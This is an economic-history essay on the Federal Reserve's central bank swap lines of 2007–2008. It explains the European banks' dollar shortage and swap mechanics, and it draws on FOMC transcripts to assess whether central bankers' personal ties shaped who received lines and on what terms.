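# Central bank swap lines and personal ties among central bankers in the 2008 crisis

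## How a dollar swap line works and why foreign banks needed one in 2007

In a central bank swap line, one central bank agrees to supply its currency to another in exchange for the other's currency, and the two exchange the sums back at the same rate on a set date. Between December 2007 and October 2008, the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) opened swap lines to fourteen foreign central banks: those of the euro area, Switzerland, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, New Zealand, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore. Each could get dollars from the Fed and lend them to commercial banks at home. Use of the lines peaked in the week ending 10 December 2008, when foreign central banks owed the Fed more than $580 billion, over a quarter of the Fed's total assets (Fleming and Klagge 2010, *The Federal Reserve's Foreign Exchange Swap Lines*). The Fed closed the programme on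 1 February 2010.

A central bank ordinarily lends its own currency to banks in its own country. During the crisis, the Fed also supplied hundreds of billions of dollars, through other central banks, to banks in Frankfurt, Zurich and London, because those banks had come to depend on dollars.

### The dollar shortage

Between the end of 2000 and the middle of 2007, international banks' foreign claims (their loans to borrowers abroad and their holdings of foreign securities) grew from $11 trillion to $31 trillion. These figures come from McGuire and von Peter's *The US dollar shortage in global banking* (2009), which reconstructs the balance sheets of national banking systems from statistics that central banks report. European banks grew fastest relative to their home economies. Swiss banks' foreign claims rose from about five times Switzerland's annual output to as much as eight times. Much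 of what the European banks bought was in dollars: loans to companies and hedge funds, US government bonds, and structured products, which are securities backed by pools of mortgages or other debts.

A bank in Frankfurt that wants to buy a dollar bond can get the dollars in three ways. It can buy them with euros, but then it loses money whenever the dollar falls, a risk most banks avoid. It can borrow them from other banks, from American money market funds (which invest savers' cash in short-term debt) or from central banks that want to deposit their dollar reserves. Or it can borrow euros from its customers at home and enter a foreign exchange swap with another private party, trading the euros for dollars today and agreeing to reverse the trade later at a fixed rate. The swap removes the currency risk, but the bank must keep renewing it, because a mortgage security can run for decades and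 78% of turnover in foreign exchange swaps in 2007 was in contracts of less than seven days.

McGuire and von Peter measure the danger as a funding gap: the dollars that banks had put into longer-term assets without longer-term dollar borrowing behind them, and so had to borrow afresh again and again until the assets matured. Since the statistics do not record maturities, they use the type of counterparty as a stand-in. Dollar claims on non-banks count as long-term, and so, in the most cautious version, do dollar debts to non-banks. The difference between the two gives a lower bound for the gap, and for the major European banks it came to $1.1–1.3 trillion by mid-2007. If one treats the roughly $1 trillion they owed to money market funds as short-term, the gap grows to $2.1–2.3 trillion; if one treats all their debts to non-banks that way, it is about $6.5 trillion. To cover the lowest of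 these sums the banks had some $400 billion from other banks, $380 billion from central banks and $800 billion through foreign exchange swaps. (The three add up to more than the gap they filled. McGuire and von Peter warn that their numbers are estimates from incomplete data.)

The arrangement worked as long as lenders renewed. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas announced that it could no longer value three of its funds, because the markets for their assets had stopped functioning, and that it was suspending withdrawals. Banks began to wonder what their counterparties were holding. They also wanted to keep their own cash because they had promised to support structured investment vehicles. These were pools of long-term assets that the banks had set up off their balance sheets and funded by selling short-term paper. Investors now refused to buy the paper, so the banks had to find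 the money elsewhere. Market participants soon reported little or no lending between banks for longer than overnight.

American banks suffered too, but they had large dollar deposits from ordinary customers, and foreign banks mostly did not. Fleming and Klagge roughly gauge the difference by comparing the rates that sixteen banks, thirteen of them foreign, reported each day for Libor, the benchmark rate for lending between banks. From January to early August 2007, the foreign banks reported paying essentially the same rate for three-month dollar loans as the three American banks. After that, they reported paying a higher rate.

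Foreign exchange swaps, the other route to dollars, became harder to use in the autumn. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Treasury and Federal Reserve Foreign Exchange Operations* (2008), from mid-November to the end of the year trading in these swaps shrank, the gap between buying and selling prices widened well beyond normal, and some dealers temporarily left the market. Foreign banks seeking dollars had added to the strain. Later, some central banks, mostly in emerging markets, withdrew their dollar deposits to help their own banking systems.

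The banks also could not easily reduce the dollar assets they had to fund. They could sell US government bonds, but they could sell structured products only at a large loss. Meanwhile, companies drew on credit lines that the banks had agreed to when conditions were better. European banks' dollar claims rose by $235 billion, or 3%, between the middle of 2007 and September 2008. The banks were therefore holding assets for longer while their lenders were lending for shorter periods. The term "dollar shortage" means that banks outside the United States could not renew the short-term dollar borrowing that funded their dollar assets.

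In a purely domestic panic, the standard remedy is for the central bank to act as lender of last resort, lending to sound banks when private lenders will not. It cannot run out of money because it creates the money. Euro and sterling loans had also become more expensive. The Federal Reserve's *Telephone Conference Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2007) includes charts that William Dudley, who managed the Fed's market operations, showed on 6 December 2007. They show the same widening of spreads in all three currencies. The European Central Bank could create as many euros as its banks needed, and the Bank of England could do the same with pounds, but neither could create dollars.

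Foreign banks could also get dollars without a swap line. Their central bank could lend them its own dollar reserves, but many central banks held less than they later borrowed through the swap lines. It could also sell its own currency for dollars on the open market, but it would have competed for those dollars with the banks it was trying to help. Some European banks could borrow from the Fed through their US offices and pass the money to head office, and they did so on a considerable scale. But a foreign bank generally had to borrow where it held its collateral, and most held theirs at home.

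The Fed had domestic reasons to offer swap lines. A foreign bank that cannot renew its dollar debts must sell dollar assets at whatever price it can get, which lowers the value of the same assets held by Americans. Its demand for cash also raises borrowing costs for American banks. Fleming and Klagge list relief for US markets among the effects the Fed expected from the lines.

### One swap, step by step

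Suppose the European Central Bank (ECB) draws $10 billion for 28 days, the amount and term of its first draw, which ran from 20 December 2007 to 17 January 2008. For illustration, suppose also that a euro costs $1.45 and the interest rate is 4.65% a year.

The policymakers of both central banks must first authorise the line and set its limit and expiry date. The ECB then asks for the $10 billion. The Fed may refuse even if the request is within the limit. According to the Federal Reserve's *Frequently asked questions* (2010), it kept the right to approve or deny each request.

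If the Fed agrees, it credits the ECB with $10 billion, and the ECB credits the Fed with the same value in euros at that day's market rate:

$10 billion ÷ 1.45 = €6.9 billion

The euros stay in the Fed's account at the ECB, where they earn no interest. The Fed agrees not to lend or invest them, because putting €6.9 billion into European markets would add to the supply of euros there, and the ECB would have to take the same amount out to keep control of its interest rates.

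The ECB then lends the dollars to banks in the euro area, and it decides which banks may bid and what collateral they must pledge. In December 2007 the ECB lent at a fixed rate, which it took from the Fed's own auction of the same day, while the Swiss National Bank let bidders compete on the rate. The Fed's auction was part of the Term Auction Facility, which offered banks in the United States loans of about 28 days. The Fed announced the facility together with the first swap lines.

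After 28 days the banks repay the ECB with interest, and the ECB pays the Fed. Money markets count 360 days to the year, so the interest comes to

$10 billion × 0.0465 × 28/360 = about $36 million

The ECB passes on all of it. It returns the $10 billion and gets back its €6.9 billion at the original $1.45, whatever the exchange rate is by then. If the euro had risen to $1.50, the Fed's euros would be worth $10.3 billion, but it would still have to return them for $10 billion. The Fed had a similar but smaller gain on the Swiss francs it took in for $4 billion on 20 December 2007, which had risen in value by $67.4 million by the end of the year. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York noted the gain in its accounts but left it out of profit because the repayment would cancel it.

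If a bank that borrowed $1 billion of the $10 billion fails in the third week, the ECB still owes the Fed the full $10 billion on day 28. The ECB can sell the failed bank's collateral, but if that collateral is in euros it must then find dollars as well, and it bears any loss. The Fed has no contract with the bank and need not know its name. This arrangement was appealing in 2007 because the ECB and the national authorities it worked with knew European banks far better than anyone in Washington did. It also meant that the Fed collected all the interest but bore none of the risk of a bank failing.

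The Fed's remaining risk was that the foreign central bank itself would not repay. The Federal Reserve states that the swaps carried no exchange rate or other market risk, which is true if the second exchange takes place. If it did not, the Fed would be left with €6.9 billion as security, held in an account at the central bank that had just defaulted. If the euro had fallen by a tenth in the meantime, those euros would be worth $9 billion and the Fed would be $1 billion short.

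In *Bankers' Trust*, a book based on interviews with former central bankers, the political scientist Aditi Sahasrabuddhe argues that the Fed had no good collateral for its swaps. The only collateral in a swap is the borrower's currency, and a crisis bad enough to stop a central bank from repaying would probably ruin its currency too. That seems too strong for the ECB or the Swiss National Bank, since it is hard to imagine a crisis in which the Fed could not sell euros for dollars at a tolerable price. But the worry is real for a country whose currency investors flee in every panic. Fed officials had to judge whether that country's central bankers would keep their word, and knowing them personally could have informed that judgment.

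### The institutions and the meetings in Basel

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, also decides on the Fed's swap lines. It has twelve voting seats, seven for the governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and five for presidents of the regional Reserve Banks. The New York Fed's president always holds one of those five, because the New York Fed carries out the committee's decisions in the markets. The ECB, in Frankfurt, issues the euro and in 2007 set monetary policy for the thirteen countries that used it.

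The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, is a bank for central banks and is owned by them. Governments set it up in 1930 to handle German reparations. Borio and Toniolo write in *One Hundred and Thirty Years of Central Bank Cooperation* that its main purpose since reparations ended has been cooperation among central banks. The BIS gave central bankers a place to meet, but it cannot create dollars and was not a party to the Fed's swap lines.

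The BIS's *Organisation, governance and activities*, a chapter of its annual report for the year to March 2008, describes how those gatherings worked just before the worst of the crisis. Governors and senior officials met every two months, normally in Basel but in Cape Town in November 2007. More than thirty governors from the main industrial and emerging economies attended the Global Economy Meeting to discuss the world economy and its risks. The All Governors' Meeting was open to all 55 member central banks and covered topics of general interest, including that year's market turmoil. The large emerging economies and the G10 also held separate meetings during the same visits. Despite its name, the G10 has eleven members: the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, Sweden, Switzerland, Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands.

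A governor's access therefore depended a good deal on his country. The head of the Bank of Mexico or the Reserve Bank of India could not sit with the G10. Governors of many smaller economies could attend only the All Governors' Meeting, and those from central banks outside the 55 members had no right to attend even that. The structure has since changed. According to the BIS's *The Basel Process*, the Global Economy Meeting now has 30 member central banks and another 22 whose governors attend as observers, and a smaller committee of 19 prepares proposals for it.

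Central bankers had long eaten together behind closed doors in bad times. The Los Angeles Times' *Central Bankers Confer Over Market Turmoil* describes a working dinner in 1987 that lasted nearly three hours and was attended by officials from eleven industrial nations. Afterward Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Fed, told the reporter, "All I can say is that we had a very good dinner." The dinners at the BIS were invitation-only and off the record. Several of the central bankers whom Sahasrabuddhe interviewed distinguished between colleagues who were regularly at the table and others who mostly stayed outside, and some spoke of an inner circle.

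Seven officials recur in the story of the swap lines:

- Ben Bernanke chaired the Fed from 2006. He was an academic economist and an authority on the Great Depression.
- Donald Kohn, his vice chairman, had spent most of his career on the Fed's staff.
- Timothy Geithner was president of the New York Fed until January 2009, when he became Treasury secretary.
- Jean-Claude Trichet, a French civil servant by career, was president of the ECB until 2011.
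- Mervyn King, another academic economist, was governor of the Bank of England. When Trichet retired, King took over from him as chairman of the Global Economy Meeting, as the BIS (2011) announced.
- Paul Tucker ran the Bank of England's market operations and became a deputy governor in 2009.
- Masaaki Shirakawa became governor of the Bank of Japan in April 2008, too late for the first lines. He had earlier represented the bank in New York.

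Some of these central bankers had known each other since long before the crisis. Bernanke and King had shared an office suite at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s, and King and Trichet had met at Cambridge decades before, when Trichet was studying the British tax system. *Bankers' Trust* also acknowledges that the three saw the crisis differently. King at first thought the other two were overreacting.

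Sahasrabuddhe argues in the introduction to *Bankers' Trust* that personal ties between central bankers shaped who got help and on what terms. Governors with strong ties to the lender could expect the best terms, those with looser ties would face limits, and those with none would have to look elsewhere. Trust here means one official's confidence in a particular counterpart, not in that person's institution or collateral. The most obvious rival explanation is that the Fed helped the places where American banks had the most at stake. Sahasrabuddhe accepts that this exposure is a key predictor of who received a line, and adds that trust could do nothing for a small, poor economy because it would be "doubling a near-zero probability".

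Personal ties and the size of banking systems are hard to separate as explanations for the swap lines, because the governors who met most often also ran the central banks of the largest financial centres. Every foreign central bank in the G10, the governors' innermost formal group, got dollars through its own line or through the ECB, which fits both explanations. But eight of the fourteen lines went to countries outside the G10, including New Zealand and Brazil, so membership was not a condition. Governors who knew one another may have set up the lines faster than strangers could have, and acquaintance may have tipped the choice between applicants. It is also possible that people who had never met would have made the same agreements, because the dollar shortage left few alternatives.

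## What Fed transcripts show about 2007: talks in September, first lines in December

The Fed publishes transcripts of FOMC meetings about five years later, and they show how the first swap agreement developed almost day by day, at least from the American side. Bernanke and Trichet began discussing joint action before 18 September 2007. The committee approved a line for the ECB on 6 December, nearly four months after BNP Paribas froze its funds. Even if confidence between the two men made the agreement possible, something delayed it for at least eleven weeks.

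### The September plan

In August the Fed's public response was domestic. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of the Federal Open Market Committee Conference Call* of 10 August opens with Bernanke warning that markets were still fragile and that there were difficulties with commercial paper, the short-term debt that companies sell to investors. In its *FOMC statement* (2007) that day, the Fed promised to supply enough reserves to keep the overnight interest rate near its target and reminded banks that they could borrow at the discount window, its standing facility for lending to individual banks. In the *FOMC statement* (2007) of 17 August, the committee warned of growing risks to the economy. Neither statement mentions foreign central banks.

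The Fed also made discount window loans cheaper on 17 August, but few banks borrowed because of the stigma. A bank that borrowed from the Fed risked looking as if nobody else would lend to it.

The committee took up both problems, stigma at home and the dollar shortage in Europe, on the afternoon of 18 September, after cutting interest rates by half a percentage point that morning. In the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on September 18, 2007*, the full transcript, Bernanke says that he and his colleagues had talked with Europe "at various times" about a swap line but had not yet brought the matter to the committee. The ECB had already had a thirty-day line of up to $50 billion in September 2001, which Investment Executive described in *Fed ECB move to increase liquidity*. Bernanke's conversations, particularly those with Trichet, had produced a new plan. The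 Fed and the ECB would auction dollars to banks at the same time, and the ECB would get its dollars through a swap. The Swiss National Bank wanted to join.

The staff calculated that the Fed would auction $20 billion of 28-day loans each week for four weeks, bringing the total to $80 billion by the time the first loans fell due. The ECB could draw up to $10 billion a week and the Swiss National Bank up to $5 billion, for totals of up to $40 billion and $20 billion. The combined total could reach $140 billion. Brian Madigan, a senior Fed staff member, added that the two European central banks had asked for the lines only on a preliminary basis.

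Most of the questions were about who would be lending to whom. Richard Fisher, president of the Dallas Fed, asked whether a bank such as BNP Paribas could bid in both America and Europe, and the staff told him it could. Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed objected that a German bank might be in trouble that the German authorities knew about and the Fed did not, so he wanted European banks to borrow from the ECB. Karen Johnson, the staff economist who presented the swap proposal, replied that the Fed could not shut the licensed American offices of foreign banks out of its auctions without overturning its policy of treating them like domestic banks. The swap would instead give those banks the option of borrowing dollars from the ECB, and the staff hoped they would use it.

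Geithner made the same case, saying that without a swap line the Fed might become the only source of dollars for a large foreign bank that its home central bank could judge better. This argument for relying on the ECB rests on what the ECB knew about European banks, not on who ran the ECB. Johnson likewise based his assurance that the lines carried almost no credit risk on the financial position of the two central banks.

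### Doubts about the auctions, few about the swap

Jeffrey Lacker of the Richmond Fed opposed the auctions at length. He argued that banks were paying high rates for longer loans because lenders had become unsure which borrowers were safe and because cash had become valuable. In his view, the Fed knew little that the market did not and could only lend more cheaply, which would subsidise the riskiest borrowers and lead everyone to expect a rescue the next time. Bernanke answered that markets can run so short of cash that prices no longer reflect what assets are worth, and that central banks exist to lend against good collateral at such times.

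Lacker was more comfortable with the swap. He worried that it might look like a disguised way of giving money to the ECB, but if foreign authorities wanted to lend dollars to their own banks and bear the risk, he thought it reasonable for the Fed to provide them. Fisher feared that the public would see a bailout of Europeans, but said he did not oppose a swap line and asked whether the Fed could open one without changing its existing lending facilities. Janet Yellen of the San Francisco Fed said she would happily approve swaps for both central banks whether or not the auctions went ahead. William Poole of the St. Louis Fed was troubled by Britain's absence from the plan. He assumed this was Britain's choice, but he expected investors to ask why and thought the answer might make things worse in London.

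Nobody at the meeting opposed the swap itself, but Bernanke had said at the outset that there would be no vote. Markets were improving, and he wanted the plan ready in case they stopped improving. Several members said they were glad to have more time. Gary Stern of the Minneapolis Fed said he would have found the proposal more compelling a week or two earlier. Donald Kohn thought his colleagues were losing sight of the danger that banks that had to renew their borrowing every one to four days would be reluctant to lend, and could fail quickly if a lender got nervous. Geithner told those who wanted more time not to take too much. Bernanke closed by warning that he might be back in three days, a week, or two weeks.

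It took him eleven weeks. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* for 11 December report that conditions improved somewhat in late September and October and then deteriorated. By early December the gap between the cost of borrowing for one or three months and the expected overnight rate had risen above its September peak. Banks were paying an annual rate of about 11% to borrow for the two days spanning the end of the year.

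### 6 December and the ECB's condition

The next discussion took place by video link on 6 December. The auctions were now called the Term Auction Facility, and no European central bank was taking part in them. In the Federal Reserve's *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on December 6, 2007*, Bernanke says the Fed had believed for some time that a swap with the ECB would help. Banks in Europe ran short of dollars early in the day, and their bidding often pushed up the American overnight rate before the New York Fed could respond. But the ECB had been unwilling to take a swap "except in the context of some kind of broader operation". When the Fed told other central banks about its auctions, the ECB, which had met that same day, replied that it would like a swap line after all.

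Stern asked whether the ECB wanted the line regardless of what happened to the auctions. "Only if we use the TAF," Bernanke said.

In September, Bernanke had told the committee that it could adopt either the auctions or the swap without the other, and Yellen and Fisher had both taken up the possibility of a swap alone. But by his December account, the ECB had not been offering that. Geithner may have hinted as much in September when he said it was hard to know whether a swap alone would be "ideal or feasible".

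Bernanke did not explain why the ECB would refuse dollars its banks needed unless the Fed also lent to banks at home, and the ECB has published no transcript of its own meetings. The most likely reason is a version of the stigma that kept American banks away from the discount window. Opening a swap line on its own would have signalled that European banks could not find dollars and that the ECB had asked the Fed for help. As part of a wider operation, the same line could have looked like a joint response to a shared problem. The ECB did present it that way in its announcement of 12 December, *Measures designed to address elevated pressures in short-term funding markets* (2007), which refers to "joint action with the Federal Reserve" and describes the ECB's dollar loans as operations in connection with the Term Auction Facility. It mentions the swap line only as the means by which the Fed would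 provide the dollars.

The exchange rate may have been another worry. In September the dollar fell to a record low against the euro. Central banks had mostly used swap lines to get currency for intervening in the foreign exchange market, so traders might have taken a lone swap as a sign that intervention was coming. Poole raised this fear in December, but we can only guess whether anyone at the ECB shared it.

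The Fed also preferred not to be seen acting alone, and for much the same reason. Charles Plosser of the Philadelphia Fed worried that the auctions would look like panic. Kohn thought this less likely if many central banks acted at once, because investors would be less inclined to suspect the Fed of secretly rescuing one or two large American firms.

The ECB's terms influenced American policy. Several members would have preferred just to cut the discount rate again, which was easier to explain. Bernanke's main objection was practical. Nobody knew how low the rate had to go, and too low a rate might bring in more borrowers than the New York Fed could handle. He added that the foreign partners had explicitly said they would not take part if the Fed only cut the discount rate, and that the auctions made them eager to join.

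### Poole's question about reserves

On the call, Poole asked what a swap would give the ECB that it didn't already have. The ECB already owned a great many dollars, on deposit at the New York Fed or in US government bonds.

Nathan Sheets, who had taken over the international briefing from Johnson, agreed that the euro area's central banks held roughly $200 billion in reserves, ten times the proposed line. Johnson and William Dudley had raised the same concern in a memo to the committee in September. Sheets answered that a cooperative arrangement would give the Fed advance notice of the ECB's plans and help the Fed keep control of interest rates.

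The Fed steers the overnight rate by adjusting how much money banks hold in their accounts with it. If the ECB had lent out dollars from its own deposit at the New York Fed, the money would have ended up in those accounts and tended to push the rate down. A swap also adds money to those accounts, but the New York Fed knows the amount and date beforehand and can remove an equal sum by other means.

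Fisher said the answer satisfied him, but Poole was not satisfied. At the next meeting Bernanke offered a further reason: the ECB and the Swiss found it bureaucratically easier to keep their reserves separate from the money they would lend. Such a modest justification for an international agreement suggests that the first lines mattered less for the dollars, which the ECB could have found without them, than for letting the two central banks act together and be seen doing so.

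The committee approved the ECB's line by nine votes to one, with Poole against and two of the twelve seats empty. The line was for up to $20 billion, in draws of no more than $10 billion, and would lapse after 180 days unless the committee extended it. Bernanke had asked for an immediate vote because he had promised to get back to Trichet.

### The announcement, and what the Bank of England did

The Swiss request, for $4 billion, arrived in time for the committee's regular meeting on Tuesday 11 December. According to the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on December 11, 2007*, Poole again voted no for the same reason, and added his warning about currency intervention. Bernanke said the announcement would present the swaps as part of a plan for money markets, which would presumably keep people from reading them as currency intervention. The vote was again nine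 to one.

The lines were smaller than those in the September plan, and the staff had also changed the auctions in the meantime:

| | Plan discussed on 18 September | Terms in December |
|---|---|---|
| Swap line for the ECB | up to $40 billion | up to $20 billion |
| Swap line for the Swiss National Bank | up to $20 billion | up to $4 billion |
| The Fed's own auctions | $20 billion a week for four weeks | up to $20 billion each, two before the new year, then one every two weeks |
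| Most that one bank could win | 20% of an auction | 10% of an auction |
| Smallest bid | $50 million | $10 million |
| Limit on a bank's longer-term borrowing from the Fed | 80% of the value of its collateral | 50% of the value of its collateral |

On Wednesday 12 December the Fed, the ECB, the Swiss National Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada made a joint announcement. Only the first three were lending dollars. The ECB would offer banks its $20 billion in two parts, for 28 days from 20 December and for 35 days from 27 December. The Bank of Canada had already planned some auctions of its own and announced them at the same time. The Japanese and Swedish central banks issued statements of support.

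The Bank of England took no swap line. It held two sterling auctions of £10 billion each. Bernanke pointed out that each was worth about as much as one of the Fed's auctions at the exchange rate of the day. But British banks that needed dollars would still have to exchange the pounds for them in a market that was working badly. On 6 December Bernanke had called the British operations "unrelated". He valued them for their timing, because simultaneous announcements would show that the major central banks were in touch with one another.

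Bernanke did not say why the Bank of England wanted no dollars. Its governor, Mervyn King, had long known Bernanke, yet the Bank went without a line while the Swiss got one, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which friendship produces swap lines. A central bank has to ask for a line before personal ties can help it get one, and perhaps King, who at first thought his colleagues were overreacting, didn't see the need.

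### Where the time went

The delay from August to December had several overlapping causes. One was a calm in the markets from about mid-September until some time in November, when conditions were good enough that Bernanke saw no reason to act and many of his colleagues were relieved. The calm explains perhaps half of the four-month delay, but not August and early September, when conditions were bad. Kevin Warsh, one of the governors, described a day about a week before the September meeting as among the darkest of the previous six weeks.

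Technical preparation took up part of those early weeks. Bernanke said in September that the staff had started on the plan "some weeks ago". The Fed had never run auctions like these, so it had to write rules, arrange to take bids by telephone, check collateral at twelve Reserve Banks and, later in the autumn, do practice runs. The swap needed far less preparation. The resolution the committee passed on 6 December was three sentences long, and the ECB got its first dollars two weeks later.

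Doubters within the FOMC take up many pages of the transcripts, but they had limited power to delay the auctions or the swap. The auctions required a change of regulation, which only the Board of Governors could make. All five governors approved them in a written vote, on Friday 7 December according to Bernanke and on Monday 10 December according to the Federal Reserve's minutes. The firmest opponents of the auctions, Lacker, Stern and Poole, were all Reserve Bank presidents and had no vote on them. The swap did need the committee's approval, but only one man opposed it. Bernanke may still have been reluctant to override the presidents, because their banks would have to run the auctions and he had promised in September to seek at least their consent.

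The ECB's condition was probably an especially important cause of the delay because it made the other causes matter. A swap line alone was quick to prepare and had almost no opponents, but the ECB would accept one only alongside a larger measure, which was controversial and slow to build. If the ECB had accepted the line alone, the Fed could very likely have opened it in September, perhaps sooner. It is less clear whether the ECB would then have drawn on it during the October calm.

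### Had the leaders already settled it?

Sahasrabuddhe argues that central banks' internal deliberations were largely pro forma because their leaders had already agreed among themselves. The December votes fit this rather well. The ECB asked for its line and the FOMC approved it on the same day, while Trichet waited for an answer. On 11 December, before voting on the Swiss line, the members had a draft of the joint press release and heard Bernanke describe the Swiss auction that it would announce and the line would fund. He told them that he had been in touch with the whole G10. A refusal at that point would have embarrassed the Fed in front of most of the world's large central banks.

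The debate over the auctions, by contrast, seems to have been more than a formality, because the staff changed the design in response. In September Rosengren had warned that five shaky banks could take an entire auction if each was allowed 20% of it, and others had complained that a $50 million minimum would shut out small banks. By December the staff had lowered the cap to 10% and the minimum to $10 million, and Sandy Krieger of the New York Fed said on the call that both changes responded to the committee's comments. Fisher, who said he had initially been a sceptic, told the call that the improvements had won him over.

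The committee did not adopt Bernanke and Trichet's plan at the September meeting, but Bernanke never asked it to. Before anyone spoke, he had already decided to wait. We can't tell whether the members would have agreed, so the meeting is weaker evidence against the claim than it might seem.

A bigger problem is that for most of the autumn the leaders had not agreed on the swap the Fed wanted. The Fed had wanted it for some time, but the ECB had refused it on those terms, even though Bernanke and Trichet were talking throughout the period when the plan took shape. If their relationship sped things up, it did so at the very end, when the request and approval came within one day. Even that speed was partly due to staff work in September, when Johnson presented a version of the same swap.

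The transcripts don't include the conversations that would show how much the relationship mattered. Bernanke mentions his talks with Trichet without giving dates or repeating what either man said, and it isn't clear which of them first suggested joint auctions. The discussion at the ECB on 6 December is also missing. Meetings abroad come up only in passing. For example, Kohn said on the December call that he had heard other central bankers talk about stigma a couple of weeks earlier, probably on the trip to South Africa where he also spoke with Paul Tucker of the Bank of England.

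The members also knew that the public would one day read their words. Before the September discussion, Geithner asked the Fed's general counsel whether a closed session meant a transcript with the normal release or no transcript. The counsel said there would be a transcript. So if no one in these meetings vouches for Trichet or expresses doubt about him, that is only weak evidence that nobody had thought about whether to trust him.

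## What the record shows about autumn 2008: from $67 billion to no limit in four weeks

By the middle of September 2008, the two swap lines from December 2007 had grown from $24 billion to $67 billion. The ECB could draw $55 billion and the Swiss National Bank $12 billion, and they had used nearly all of it. *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines* (Sheets, Truman and Lowery, 2018) puts the amount outstanding at $62 billion. The paper is an insiders' account, since Nathan Sheets had briefed the FOMC on the first lines and his co-authors worked at the US Treasury in the crisis years.

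European banks had wanted more dollars for months. Fleming and Klagge write that the ECB and the Swiss National Bank stopped lending dollars in February and March 2008 because markets had improved. They resumed at the end of March, after the collapse of the New York investment bank Bear Stearns. From then on, banks in the ECB's auctions bid for far more than it could lend under its cap, while the Fed sharply enlarged its own auctions in the United States. The lines grew a little over the summer, but never enough to meet the demand.

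### The vote on 16 September

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September. The FOMC's regular meeting the next morning started late. Geithner stayed away to deal with the troubled insurance company AIG, so Christine Cumming of the New York Fed took his seat.

*FOMC Transcript 2008 Released*, from the investment news site Hedge Fund Alpha, reprints the opening of the discussion, in which Dudley told the committee that the worst stress was probably in the supply of dollars to foreign banks. The overnight Libor rate for dollars was 6.44% that day, compared with the Fed's 2% target for the American overnight rate. European bidding was spilling over into New York, as in 2007, but much more violently. On Monday the American rate had climbed to 6% by late morning and fallen almost to zero by the end of the day, even though the New York Fed had put $70 billion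 into the market.

Bernanke added swap lines to the agenda on the spot. He asked for temporary authority to use them as needed, preferably without a limit, "so I know I've got my own bazooka here". The committee agreed unanimously to let its Foreign Currency Subcommittee enlarge the existing lines and open new ones until 30 January 2009. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, which list no countries or amounts, the purpose was to let the Fed respond promptly to requests from foreign central banks.

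The subcommittee consisted of the chairman and vice chairman of the FOMC and the vice chairman of the Board of Governors, who in September 2008 were Bernanke, Geithner and Kohn. The ECB's first line had needed a vote of the full committee, but now the staff could take a foreign central bank's request to these three, who could tell the New York Fed to go ahead.

Delegating this power gave personal ties more room to matter, because these three did much of the Fed's talking to foreign governors and the committee's transcripts don't cover what they said to one another between meetings. But the people who gave them the power included Reserve Bank presidents, who had a much smaller part in those conversations. The committee agreed in a single morning to lines of any size for central banks that Bernanke had yet to name, whereas a year earlier it had spent an afternoon questioning a plan with fixed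 sums for two central banks.

### From $67 billion to $620 billion

On Thursday 18 September, two days after the new authority was granted, the Federal Reserve (2008) added $180 billion to its swap lines. The announcement came at 3 a.m. in Washington and 9 a.m. in Frankfurt. The Fed doubled the ECB's line, more than doubled the Swiss National Bank's, and opened lines for the central banks of Japan, Britain and Canada. The Bank of England, which had taken no dollars in December, could now draw up to $40 billion.

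The central banks of Australia, Sweden, Denmark and Norway joined the swap lines on 24 September. On 26 September the Federal Reserve expanded its lines with the ECB and the Swiss National Bank by a total of $13 billion so that they could offer banks one-week loans over the end of the quarter, when many banks hold back cash to make their published accounts look safer (Federal Reserve, 2008). On 29 September it added $330 billion, more than all the existing lines put together (Federal Reserve, 2008).

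| Date in 2008 | Change in the limits | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 18 September | ECB $55 billion, Switzerland $12 billion | – | $67 billion |
| 18 September | ECB to $110 billion, Switzerland to $27 billion; new lines for Japan ($60 billion), Britain ($40 billion) and Canada ($10 billion) | $180 billion | $247 billion |
| 24 September | New lines for Australia and Sweden ($10 billion each), Denmark and Norway ($5 billion each) | $30 billion | $277 billion |
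| 26 September | ECB to $120 billion, Switzerland to $30 billion | $13 billion | $290 billion |
| 29 September | ECB to $240 billion, Japan to $120 billion, Britain to $80 billion, Switzerland to $60 billion; Canada, Australia and Sweden to $30 billion each; Denmark and Norway to $15 billion each | $330 billion | $620 billion |
| 13–14 October | No cap for the ECB, Britain, Switzerland and Japan | – | No limit |

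The Fed itself published the totals of $277 billion, $290 billion and $620 billion, and they match the sums of the individual lines. The $247 billion figure is the sum of the five limits the Fed announced on 18 September.

The sizes of the swap lines don't match what we know of the central bankers' friendships. King had known Bernanke since their days at MIT, and Shirakawa had been governor of the Bank of Japan for only five months, yet on 18 September Japan's line was 50% larger than Britain's. Canada and Sweden belonged to the G10 and Australia did not, but all three had the same limit, first $10 billion and then $30 billion. If personal closeness affected these amounts at all, its effect was too small to see next to the effect of the size of each country's banks.

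Personal ties could have affected who was approached, and how soon. Four of the nine central banks got their lines only on 24 September, when the Fed had been supplying dollars to the largest central banks for days. The published record doesn't show whether those four asked late or the Fed turned to them late.

### "With some encouragement on our part"

The enlargement of 29 September is the only step that month for which the transcripts detail who asked whom. On the Federal Reserve's *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on September 29, 2008* (2008), which began at 9 a.m., Dudley said that all the foreign central banks with swap lines had decided, "with some encouragement on our part", to seek larger ones. He was still waiting for the Bank of Japan's answer but expected it shortly.

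The foreign central banks were formally the applicants, but the Fed had urged them to apply. The new limits appear to have been set by a formula rather than in nine separate negotiations, since the four largest lines doubled and the other five tripled. Dudley expected that the banks might draw much less than the new limits. He described the increase as insurance in case markets got worse, and as a way to reassure investors that the major central banks would respond in force.

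That makes it hard to see the larger lines as favours obtained by well-connected governors. Norway and Denmark got the same threefold increase as Canada. The Fed wanted to announce a large total and needed the foreign central banks to agree. Their governors might well have wondered how the news would look at home, and someone they knew at the Fed may have found it easier to persuade them. Dudley didn't say who did the encouraging.

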